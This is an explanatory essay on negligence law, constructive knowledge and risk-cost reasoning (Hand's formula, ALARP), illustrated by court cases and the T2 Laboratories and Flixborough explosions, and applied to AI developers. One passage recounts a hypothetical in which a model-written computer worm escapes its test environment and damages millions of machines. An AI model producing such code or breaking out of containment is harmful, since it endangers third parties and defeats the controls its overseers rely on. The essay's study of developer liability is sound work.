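# Duty of care, known hazards and foreseeable failure: what industrial safety implies for AI developers

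## Duty of care and what counts as knowing a hazard

Duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people whom one's activity foreseeably endangers. It binds drivers, hospitals, chemical plants and aircraft makers in England, the United States and other countries that follow the common law, which judges have built up by deciding cases. A company sued after an accident often answers that it did not know of the danger. Sometimes that is a complete defence, but it comes close to admitting negligence if a careful company would have known. Judges worked out much of this distinction in cases about barges, factories and hospitals.

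The same law applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions on a computer without a person approving each one. A test environment is a computer system meant to keep a model's actions from reaching the outside world during training or testing.

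### Basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a reactive chemical or an agent with access to other people's computers. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A loosely moored barge is the same hazard on any day, but the risk is greater in a crowded harbour with a storm coming.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides a claim into duty, breach, causation and injury, and the injured person has to prove that the claim is more likely true than not. Breach is conduct that falls short of what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. The standard is objective, so a newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as a professional. A claim also requires an injury, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a fine, but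 nobody can sue him for negligence.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care, so not knowing about a hazard is a much weaker defense. But strict liability is the exception. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard American examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. It says frontier AI development could conceivably be added to the list, but that courts are reluctant to extend it. Most companies would therefore be judged under negligence, where cases are often decided by what the company knew or should have known.

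### Four states of knowledge

When an accident happens, a company's knowledge of the hazard is in one of four states: the company knew about it, the company held the information but nobody had put it together, the company could have found out by reasonable enquiry, or nobody could have known.

A company's actual knowledge is what it in fact knew, and its constructive knowledge is what the law treats it as knowing because reasonable enquiry would have shown it. English judges use a test from 1968 that covers both. Under that test, which the UK Supreme Court repeated in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a prudent employer thinks about his workers' safety in the light of what he "knows or ought to know".

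Actual knowledge can still raise the standard of care. Mrs Baker had worked for 18 years in a knitting factory where noise of about 85 decibels had slightly damaged her hearing. An official code from 1972 set the limit at 90 decibels. The UK Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that an average employer could rely on that code until the late 1980s and was not liable in negligence before 1990. But two firms understood by the beginning of 1983 that noise below the limit would damage some workers' hearing, so the court allowed them two years to put protection in place and held them potentially liable from 1985.

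A company that investigates its hazards may therefore become liable years before a similar company that does not. Constructive knowledge is supposed to limit this reward for staying ignorant, but it does so only if judges are willing to find that the second company should have known about the hazard. The judges in *Baker* disagreed on that point. The two dissenting judges thought that the material available by 1976 should have alerted every employer, and that ear protectors were cheap enough that employers could be expected to provide them.

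Large organisations raise another problem, because the relevant knowledge may be split between employees. Suppose one bank clerk handles cash transactions above $10,000 without knowing that the bank has to report them, while a colleague knows the rule but never sees the transactions. Does the bank know that it is breaking the law? In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's conviction for knowingly failing to file such reports. The bank objected that this punished it for having a poor communications network. The judges replied, in a passage quoted in the law review article *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, that companies divide knowledge into small components, and that "the aggregate of those components constitutes the corporation's knowledge of a particular operation."

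Courts have widely accepted this doctrine of collective knowledge, but *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), an article from the law firm Covington, reports that it appears only sporadically in the case law. Diamantis objects in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that the law applies one account of knowledge to all corporations, although what counts as knowing varies with their size and industry. But the doctrine belongs to criminal law, where a prosecutor may have to prove knowledge. Someone suing for negligence needs to show only that the company ought to have known of the hazard, and a company whose test results never reach the people in charge of safety may have been careless in organizing itself that way.

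The sociologist Barry Turner thought that large accidents typically grow out of this condition. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), based on British accident inquiries from an 11-year period, he described disasters as incubating for years while people ignore or misread the signs. The essay *Disaster Incubation* quotes his starting question, which was what stops people from "acquiring and using appropriate advance warning information". A company can fail at either step, by not using the pieces of information it holds or by not acquiring information it could have found.

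In a 1984 judgment also quoted in *Baker*, an English judge said that an employer can be negligent through "an absence of initiative in seeking out knowledge" of facts that are not obvious. The judge added that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow". A company's position also affects what it is expected to know. American courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field.

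A defendant is not negligent for failing to guard against a hazard that no competent person in the same position could have known about. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal considered the cases of two men who were left paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital on 13 October 1947. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection, and phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist had inspected each ampoule, and the profession in Britain first learned of invisible cracks from a book published in 1951. The judges found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," warning against what psychologists call hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Some hospitals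 dyed the disinfectant a deep colour, which would have exposed the leak, but the Chesterfield anaesthetist had never heard of this practice, and the judges did not expect him to have.

*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) is a similar case, in which the Court of Appeal found a factory not liable for an accident whose cause was discovered only afterwards. A workman knocked a cover made of asbestos and cement into a bath of molten salt at 800 degrees Celsius. A minute or two later the bath erupted and burned the people standing near it. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years and thought them safe. After the accident, the chemical company ICI ran experiments and found that above 500 degrees the material gives off water, which turns to steam and causes an eruption every time.

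Anyone could have made ICI's discovery earlier by dropping a cover into a bath, but nobody had a reason to try. The line between "could have found out" and "nobody could have known" therefore depends less on whether a test was possible than on whether a careful company would have thought to run it. If the trade had heard of one earlier eruption, the case would probably have been decided differently.

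### How much care is reasonable

The best-known answer comes from a case about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, the *Anna C* was lying at a pier in New York, loaded with flour. Men from a tug that was moving other barges badly readjusted its mooring lines. Six barges drifted off together, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke away.

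In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had itself been careless. He made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

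B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without figures. He considered the crowded wartime harbour and the short January days, and accepted that an attendant "must go ashore at times". He held that the owner should still have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

If a $50,000 safeguard would eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 million of damage, the expected harm, P × L, is $100,000. That is twice the cost of the safeguard, so a company that leaves it out has not taken reasonable care. If the safeguard would only halve the chance of an accident, it would reduce the expected harm by $50,000, exactly what it costs, and the case could go either way.

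Often, though, nobody knows P, because a new process lacks the years of experience that a harbour has with drifting barges. The formula still helps, because dividing B by L gives the probability at which the answer changes, here 1 in 2,000. The company only needs to know whether P is above or below that figure. But if its engineers' estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss runs from $1 million down to $1,000, and both sides in a lawsuit can use the formula to support their case.

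Not knowing P is also different from P being zero. Suppose the engineers see one chance in ten that the process has a serious flaw, which would make the probability of an accident 1 in 100, and nine chances in ten that it is sound, with a probability of 1 in a million. Doing nothing then carries an expected loss of about $100,090. Fitting the safeguard regardless costs $50,000. A test for $10,000 that reveals the flaw, followed by the safeguard only where the process needs it, costs on average

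$10,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $15,090

The test is by far the cheapest option, and it is a precaution like any other. One way to interpret "reasonable enquiry" is therefore that a company has a duty to enquire when enquiring costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

The one chance in ten is itself a guess. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand called attempts to put numbers on the factors "illusory" and useful, if at all, for showing which factor decides a given case. Some legal scholars have a deeper objection. They consider it unjust that the formula adds the maker's savings and a stranger's injuries into one total, however good the estimates are.

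Companies also defend themselves by pointing to what their competitors do. Hand had dealt with that defence fifteen years before the barge case, in the Second Circuit's *The TJ Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. A weather station had broadcast forecasts twice a day. The masters of four other tows in the area took shelter, and the three who testified had all received the morning forecast or its equivalent. The evening forecast predicted worse weather, but the two tugs missed it because their only radios, which belonged to the masters, were not working. One of these two masters said he would have taken shelter if he had heard it.

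The tugs' owner argued in its defence that only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand answered that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave warnings the crew could get in no other way, so the owner could have found out about the hazard. The case was easier to decide than this principle suggests, because Hand noted that tugs had no settled custom about radios. He also accepted that custom is relevant, writing that in most cases reasonable prudence is common prudence. The court in *Baker* decided the other way because the knitting firms could point to official guidance as well as to each other's practice.

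### The kind of harm, not its exact course

Even the evening forecast hardly foretold a gale of that strength. How much of an accident does a company have to foresee?

In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The younger boy tripped over the lamp, which fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded, sending flames some thirty feet into the air. He fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim for that reason.

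In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the lower courts. It held that the workmen should have foreseen that children might play with a lamp, break it and burn themselves. It made no difference that an explosion caused the burns, or that they were worse than anyone would have predicted. Lord Reid wrote that the lamp was "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably.

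Nine months later the man burned in *Doughty* tried the same argument and lost. He said that burns from splashing were a known danger of the molten bath, and that the eruption was only a bigger splash. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had described the lamp explosion as "but a variant of the foreseeable". He held that the eruption was not, since nobody had suspected that the cover was dangerous. The distinction can be defended, but much depends on how the court describes the danger. The man in *Doughty* would have won if the court had described it as burns from hot liquid rather than as splashing.

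### Courts afterwards, regulators beforehand

In all these cases, the judges became involved after somebody had suffered a loss. Regulators can act earlier. They can set safety standards, require licences, carry out inspections, and punish violations that have hurt nobody. They can also order a company to search for hazards before it starts operating, whereas a court can only decide later whether the company should have searched.

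The two systems overlap. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but obeying the rules does not usually protect a company by itself. If only one system can be chosen, van der Merwe and colleagues prefer regulation, partly because a company cannot pay out more than it has. In the example above, a company worth $20 million can lose at most that sum. At odds of 1 in 1,000, its expected loss is $20,000, so the company would see the $50,000 safeguard as a waste of money, even though the people it endangers could lose five times as much as it could pay.

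Courts have yet to work out most of this for AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law in 2024 on companies that develop general-purpose models. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the company would plausibly be liable under existing law. They also warn that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair.

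Choi expects little sympathy for a developer who says that the model's behaviour was too unpredictable to foresee. Releasing a volatile system without proper controls can itself be careless, and, as in *Hughes*, only the general nature of the harm has to be foreseeable. He is more accommodating about industry custom. Under the ordinary standard, a developer could not use common practice as a defence if the whole industry lagged, though it would not have to adopt new, unproven research. But Choi thinks the standard for doctors and lawyers may suit AI better while methods are changing so fast. Under that standard, a professional is liable only for departing from an established custom, and following a minority school counts as due care. Courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices, but otherwise an AI company could defend itself by pointing to what its competitors do, a defence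 that Hand refused to the owner of the tugs.

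## The T2 Laboratories explosion of 2007: a hazard the owners had not looked for

T2 Laboratories, a chemical company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, had several reasons to test its process before an explosion destroyed the plant on 19 December 2007. The factory in *Doughty*, by contrast, escaped liability because nobody had a reason to test the cover that made the bath erupt. The main account of the T2 explosion is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it does not decide who is liable, so its report contains no finding of negligence.

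### The explosion

A chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 in 1996 to blend solvents. From January 2004 they also made MCMT, an additive that raises the octane rating of gasoline, in a second-hand reactor that held 2,450 gallons.

In the first of three steps, workers loaded the reactor with sodium metal, an organic compound called MCPD and a solvent called diglyme. An operator heated the mixture until the sodium melted and reacted with the MCPD, a reaction that gave off hydrogen and heat. At about 149 degrees Celsius he turned the heating off, because the reaction's own heat kept the temperature rising. At about 182 degrees he started the cooling system, which let city water into a jacket around the reactor, where the water boiled and carried heat away as steam.

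Such a reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, which makes it produce heat even faster. If the cooling cannot keep up, the result is what chemists call a runaway reaction, in which the temperature and pressure climb until the ingredients run out or the vessel bursts.

The cooling failed on the 175th batch. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners, who were off site, and ask them to return. The engineer went to the control room and then to the reactor, told a worker he thought there would be a fire, and motioned employees to get away. He returned to the control room. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the engineer, the operator and two workers who were leaving the reactor area. It injured 32 people, 28 of them members of the public working at nearby businesses.

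The investigators could not say which part of the cooling system had failed, but any of several single faults would have been enough to disable it. T2 ran the components until they broke, and a drain valve had already failed at least once since 2006.

A second reaction made the explosion violent. When the Board had T2's recipe heated in a small sealed test cell, the intended reaction took place at about 177 degrees. Above 199 degrees, which was 22 degrees hotter than T2 had been running its process, the sodium began to react with the solvent. The temperature then rose at 1,300 degrees a minute, and the pressure burst the cell.

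### What the owners knew

According to the Board, the owners were probably unaware of the second reaction. The chemist had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, but he was looking for the recipe with the best yield. He reported that the temperature never went above 193 degrees, about six degrees below the danger point.

The one-litre reactor also gave him a misleading picture of cooling, because it needed none and he sometimes even had to heat it. A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. T2's production reactor held about 9,300 litres. A vessel of that volume with the same shape as the one-litre reactor would be about 21 times as wide and have only about a twenty-first as much surface for each litre of mixture.

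T2's owners might not have discovered the hazard through reading alone. The investigators found no published information on the reactive hazards of making MCMT, but they did find a 1960 patent suggesting that sodium and diglyme react at temperatures slightly above T2's operating temperature. The report lists it among the patents related to MCMT, apparently the ones T2 used in its research.

Problems at the plant itself were clearer warnings. The first full-scale batch produced unexpected heat, so T2 added cooling to the first step. The reaction ran away in Batch 5, and Batch 10 also became hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, which made it impossible to isolate the cause. After Batch 11, the engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. T2 made its batches a third larger at Batch 42, in July 2005, and the Board found no record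 of a new analysis. By December 2007, the plant was making three batches a week.

T2 therefore had actual knowledge that the first step could run away, because it had done so in 2004. It did not know about the second reaction, but a test that went a few degrees higher could have revealed it. The Board gives the root cause as a failure to recognize the runaway hazard. That finding is slightly too lenient, because the owners had seen a runaway in Batch 5 and treated it as something an operator could control. Employees expected the engineer to deal with the next one.

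One of T2's design consultants had also told the company to carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured search for ways a process can go wrong. The Board found no evidence that T2 ever did. The fire destroyed some of the company's records, so a study could have been lost, but the reactor's emergency vent also suggests that none was done. The vent had a rupture disk, a plate that breaks to release pressure. The engineer had sized it for the hydrogen produced in normal operation, and it was set to break at 400 pounds per square inch. At that setting, probably no size of disk would have saved the reactor once the second reaction began. A setting of 75 pounds would probably have let the MCPD and solvent boil off earlier, taking heat with them. To use the lower setting, T2 might have had to redesign its third step, which also ran under pressure.

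The owners' best excuse, that they lacked the relevant training, would be weak in a negligence case. Both had worked in the chemical industry, but neither had worked with reactive processes. In a 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments, only 11 percent required students to study process safety. But manufacturers are held to an expert standard, and a company can hire expertise it lacks, as T2 did when it brought in consultants, one of whom told it to look for hazards.

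### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP assumes that a plant is safe when it runs as designed, so a team looks for departures from the design. The team divides the process into parts, such as a pipe or a vessel, and writes down what each part is supposed to do. It then combines each part's flow, temperature and pressure with a fixed set of guide words. "No" applied to a flow means the flow stops, "more" applied to temperature means overheating, and "other than" can mean the wrong substance is in the pipe. For every departure that could happen, the team records the causes, the consequence and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards look weak, or nobody knows the consequence, someone has to follow it up.

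Applied to T2's cooling water shortly before the accident, the guide word "no" might have produced this record, based on the facts in the accident report:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and purpose | Cooling jacket: city water boils off and removes heat from the first step |
| Departure | No flow of cooling water |
| Causes | Supply valve fails closed; air system that moves the valves fails; mineral scale blocks the pipe |
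| Consequence | Mixture keeps heating itself above 182 degrees; what happens then is unknown |
| Safeguards | Manual bypass valve, no longer mentioned in the operating instructions; backup water on site but not immediately available; rupture disk sized for normal operation |
| Follow-up | Test the mixture at higher temperatures; provide a second water supply; recalculate the emergency vent |

The most useful entry in a HAZOP is a consequence marked as unknown. Guide words can help a team notice that it does not know what happens at 199 degrees, even though they cannot reveal that sodium reacts with diglyme at that temperature. The Board thought a comprehensive HAZOP would probably have led T2 to test the reaction and find the limits of its cooling and venting.

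A hazard analysis can also miss a serious hazard. In 1998 a runaway reaction at a Morton International dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine workers. Morton had analysed the hazards of the process in 1990 and again in 1995, but neither study considered a runaway. The guide words make such an omission less likely, but the team still has to take "no cooling" seriously. Researchers have since tried hazard analysis on language models, where it is often less clear what the parts are.

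### A rule based on a list

Federal law required this kind of study at many chemical plants, but not at T2. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced the requirement in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). OSHA had begun looking for stronger rules after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people.

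The current text of eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires an employer to collect data on how its chemicals react and then carry out a process hazard analysis. The employer can use HAZOP or another suitable method, and the team doing the analysis must include someone with experience of the process. The team must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic and what would happen if the safeguards failed. The employer must document how it resolves the team's recommendations, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years. Under a separate requirement called management of change, an employer must consider the technical basis for a change to a process and its effect on safety before making it.

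These rules would have addressed T2's omissions. T2 would have had to consider the runaway in Batch 5 in its hazard analysis, and it would probably have had to review the larger batches before Batch 42. But the standard covers only processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, or with at least 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases or liquids. T2 used no listed chemical. OSHA tested a mixture of the ingredients for the first step and found it did not meet the definition of a flammable liquid.

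The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) had criticized this approach five years before the explosion. Only 38 of the 137 chemicals on OSHA's list were there because they were highly reactive. OSHA had chosen those 38 using the National Fire Protection Association's 1975 ratings, which were meant for emergency crews. The ratings measure how unstable a substance is by itself. They don't cover its reactions with substances other than water, or the temperature and pressure of a particular process, so a list based on them was unlikely to include sodium in hot diglyme.

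The advantage of a list is that an employer can check in advance whether the rule applies. The Environmental Protection Agency, which has a similar rule to protect the public, tried to define reactive substances and concluded that it lacked the technical information to do so. Two industry associations told OSHA in 1996 that wider coverage would be expensive and bring little benefit, and that small businesses would bear much of the extra cost. T2 was a small business, and much of the harm from its explosion fell on people next door.

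### How many of the hazards were already known?

The 2002 study also shows how often companies could have known about the danger. The Board's investigators searched more than 40 sources and found 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. The accidents killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither agency's process safety rules covered.

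More than 90 percent of the accidents involved hazards already described in literature available to the industry. This figure is probably rough, because the same report says there was too little information to determine the type of reaction in 23 percent of the accidents. It is also easier to find the right handbook entry after an explosion has shown which two chemicals to look up. *CSB Study & Report* (2004), a slide on OSHA's website, states the finding more strongly, saying that the information needed to prevent the accidents was publicly available in over 90 percent of cases. But even with a published warning that two chemicals react, a company may not know how much cooling or venting its own reactor needs.

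The 37 accidents for which some information about causes was available support the same conclusion more directly. Only one involved a hazard that was previously unknown, as the one in *Doughty* was. In more than 60 percent, the company had done too little to identify or evaluate its hazards. These accidents may not be typical, since someone had to investigate each one well enough to report a cause.

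Companies did not always use the easy ways of identifying chemical hazards. Several computer programs can predict which chemicals are dangerous together, sometimes without a laboratory test. Five of the nine companies in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's survey considered such programs "not valuable", though the Board did not ask whether they had tried them.

The study recommended that OSHA extend its standard to dangerous combinations of chemicals and conditions, and that it keep better records of reactive accidents. According to its *Status Change Summary* (2021), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed the recommendation about records after finding OSHA's action acceptable. In August 2026 the standard still relied on the list, so it would probably still not cover T2's process.

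### Recognized hazards

When no specific standard applies, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause requires every employer to keep its workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. British employers have a broader duty to reduce risk, whether or not anyone recognized the hazard.

The best-known American test of whether an employer has failed in its duty to remove a hazard comes from a construction accident. On 16 September 1971 a foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader as it towed an air compressor down a dirt ramp. The engine stalled, and he was killed. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA penalties, described the accident in *National Realty & Construction Company, Inc*. The D.C. Circuit, a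 federal appeals court in Washington, then heard the case. Under its 1973 judgment, which the Commission quoted in *Pratt & Whitney Aircraft, A Division of United Aircraft Corp*, OSHA must prove that the employer failed to remove a hazard, that the hazard was recognized, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce the danger.

The Kentucky OSH Review Commission, which applies a similar state law, explains that a hazard is "recognized" if the employer knew of it or if it is common knowledge in the industry. An employer that knows less than its competitors can therefore break the law without knowing about the hazard.

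An employer can still defeat a citation for a hazard that looks obvious if OSHA cannot prove that the hazard was recognized. OSHA once cited a company for letting employees work about 125 feet above the ground without safety belts, but OSHRC rejected the charge because the evidence did not show that either the company or its industry recognized the practice as hazardous. OSHA can also argue that common sense makes a hazard obvious, but the National Law Review reports that OSHA's own policy limits that argument to flagrant cases.

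The government does not have to show that anyone foresaw the particular accident. In *Brennan v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Com'n* (1974), three workers died and two were seriously injured in a place where hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, could build up. A hearing examiner asked whether the employer could have foreseen the incident as it happened. The federal appeals court held that the examiner should have asked about the general hazard of the gas building up. The reasoning is close to that in *Hughes*, where the workmen had to foresee burns but not the explosion.

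Whether the hazard at T2 counted as recognized would depend largely on how OSHA described it. Few people could have known about sodium reacting with diglyme in the production of MCMT, since T2 had at most one American competitor. But engineering textbooks described runaway reactions caused by poor cooling, and *Brennan* supports using the more general description. Industry standards, which OSHA often uses to prove recognition, would have helped less. In 2002 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that no industry consensus standard had been identified for managing reactive hazards.

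The federal test also has a gap that negligence law does not. If a whole industry fails to investigate a hazard, OSHA may have no common knowledge to point to, even if a cheap experiment would have revealed the danger. The Washington Administrative Code's *Provide a workplace free from recognized hazards* (2018) closes much of this gap, because a note to the rule also treats a hazard as recognized if the employer "knew or should have known" about it. Under that wording, the six degrees that the chemist left untested would count against T2 even if every other manufacturer had stopped at the same temperature.

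## The Flixborough explosion of 1974 and the British duty to reduce risk

The chemical works at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in eastern England, was much larger than T2's plant. Its engineers could have discovered what destroyed it by reading a manufacturer's handbook, whereas T2's owners would have had to run an experiment.

The Nypro (UK) Limited works at Flixborough exploded on Saturday 1 June 1974 with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, injured 36 others on the site, and damaged 1,821 houses outside it. A Court of Inquiry heard 173 witnesses, and the Department of Employment published the findings as *The Flixborough disaster* (1975). The Court's task was to find the causes, and it declined to divide the blame between individuals.

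### The bypass pipe

Nypro made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. Six reactors stood in a row, each 14 inches lower than the one before. Cyclohexane, a liquid that resembles petrol, flowed through them at 155 degrees Celsius and 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre, more than eight times atmospheric pressure. The pipes between the reactors were 28 inches wide and contained bellows, flexible sections that absorb the movement of hot metal.

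On the evening of 27 March 1974, cyclohexane began leaking from the fifth reactor. The next morning the area's manager found a crack about six feet long. At a meeting that day, those present decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth, and restart the plant. Only one engineer there was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked or whether the other five had the same fault. Everyone treated the connection as routine plumbing, and nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

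The widest suitable pipe on the site measured 20 inches. Nypro's staff calculated that it could carry the flow, and checked that it could withstand the pressure as a straight pipe. But the bypass needed two bends because of the difference in height, and nobody did any calculations for that shape. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The fitters, whose workmanship the Court praised, finished the pipe on the evening of 29 March, and the plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

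The bends mattered because of the bellows at either end. The pressure pushed on each end of the bypass with a force of about 38 tonnes. Since the two forces acted along parallel lines at different heights, they tended to turn the pipe, and the bellows had to resist with a sideways force:

sideways force = end force × (height difference ÷ distance between the bellows)

The sideways force came to about 2.8 tonnes, on parts whose makers had not designed them to take any. Scaffold poles carried the pipe's weight, but nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways. The engineer who had worried about the crack sketched a proper support, but nobody built it.

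Nypro's engineers did not read the bellows manufacturer's guide, which explained with diagrams that two bellows must not be out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe has adequate support. The Court thought it plain that they would have recognized the danger if they had. They also did not consult the British Standard for pipework, which called for a test at 1.3 times the design pressure. The Court took this to mean more than 11 kilograms per square centimetre, the pressure at which the plant's safety valves opened. Nypro tested the bypass for leaks at 9 kilograms per square centimetre. According to The Chemical Engineer (2024), the bellows were very likely to fail at about 10.5, so the safety valves would have opened too late to save them. The Court concluded that the Standard's test would almost certainly have broken the bypass before any cyclohexane was in it.

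Nobody in 1974 could have reliably calculated the pressure at which the bypass would fail, and the Court had to commission experiments to find it. That would have been a poor defence for Nypro, because its engineers did not need the exact figure. The guide warned against the arrangement, and the standard test would have exposed the weakness.

### Who should have checked

The works engineer had left early in 1974, and Nypro had not replaced him. A man with an electrical background coordinated the engineering department, a job the Court thought he should never have been given. The two most senior managers were chemical engineers with no training in mechanical engineering. Nypro knew about this weakness and had told its staff that they could call an experienced engineer from the National Coal Board, which owned 45 percent of the company. Nobody consulted him, but he testified that he would have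 insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors before a restart.

The Court found no evidence that Nypro put production before safety, but it had no doubt that the wish to resume production led people to overlook the danger. These findings are consistent because nobody at the meeting saw a risk to weigh against the lost output.

The Court considered the original plant well designed and concluded that the bypass had destroyed its integrity. It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. Calculations and tests done before a modification show only that the plant was safe as it then stood, so someone has to check whether they still apply to the changed part and everything connected to it. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) now draws the same lesson, that every plant modification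 needs a rigorous review.

Such a rule works only if people recognize a modification, and the staff at Nypro thought they were just fitting a pipe. The Court considered the combination of errors there "very unlikely ever to be repeated", but 31 years later T2 increased its batch size by a third, apparently without a new analysis.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The bill for the Health and Safety at Work Act was already before Parliament when Flixborough exploded, although IChemE lists the Act among the laws that followed the disaster. It became law on 31 July 1974. Employers must protect the health and safety of their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they owe a similar duty to members of the public whom their business might endanger. Breaking either duty is a crime, even if nobody has been hurt. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable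 practicability*, prosecutors need to prove only that the work created a risk of injury and do not have to identify a specific mistake.

The phrase "reasonably practicable" was older than the Act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner when the unsupported side of an underground road fell on him. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's main safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the judgment. Before any accident, the mine's owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Safety engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

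In the terms of Hand's formula, the owner must take a precaution unless

B > D × P × L

where D is the disproportion factor. Hand in effect set D at 1. The British duty is stricter because D is larger, although the courts have never said how large. HSE has no formula for it either, but its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

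UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's method from the association of British pipeline operators, gives an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The checklist's money values are out of date, but HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a current figure of £2,264,000 for a death, in 2025 prices. Removing the risk altogether is therefore worth

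20 × £2,264,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £11,320

According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £113,000. If all 20 victims were workers, a factor of 3 would lower the limit to about £34,000. Counting injuries would raise these figures slightly, and discounting future benefits would reduce them.

Suppose the only effective safeguard costs £200,000, almost 18 times the estimated benefit. With the limit at a factor of 10, the company could leave it out if its estimates were right, but according to the checklist, inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If an explosion is three times as likely as the engineers think, the limit rises to about £340,000, and the company has to buy the safeguard. UKOPA says that a narrow result like this would not be a compelling reason to refuse. If nobody can estimate the benefit well enough to decide,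 UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) tells operators to take precautions anyway.

The calculation does not apply to risks above HSE's upper limits, which the same guide gives as a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A company must reduce such a risk or, except in unusual circumstances, stop the activity. HSE also does not let companies use the calculation to justify doing less than established good practice. Under that rule, Nypro could not have argued that the pressure test was too expensive, however unlikely an explosion seemed.

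### The reversed burden of proof

Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. This reverses the usual burden of proof in criminal cases. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to put the burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975).

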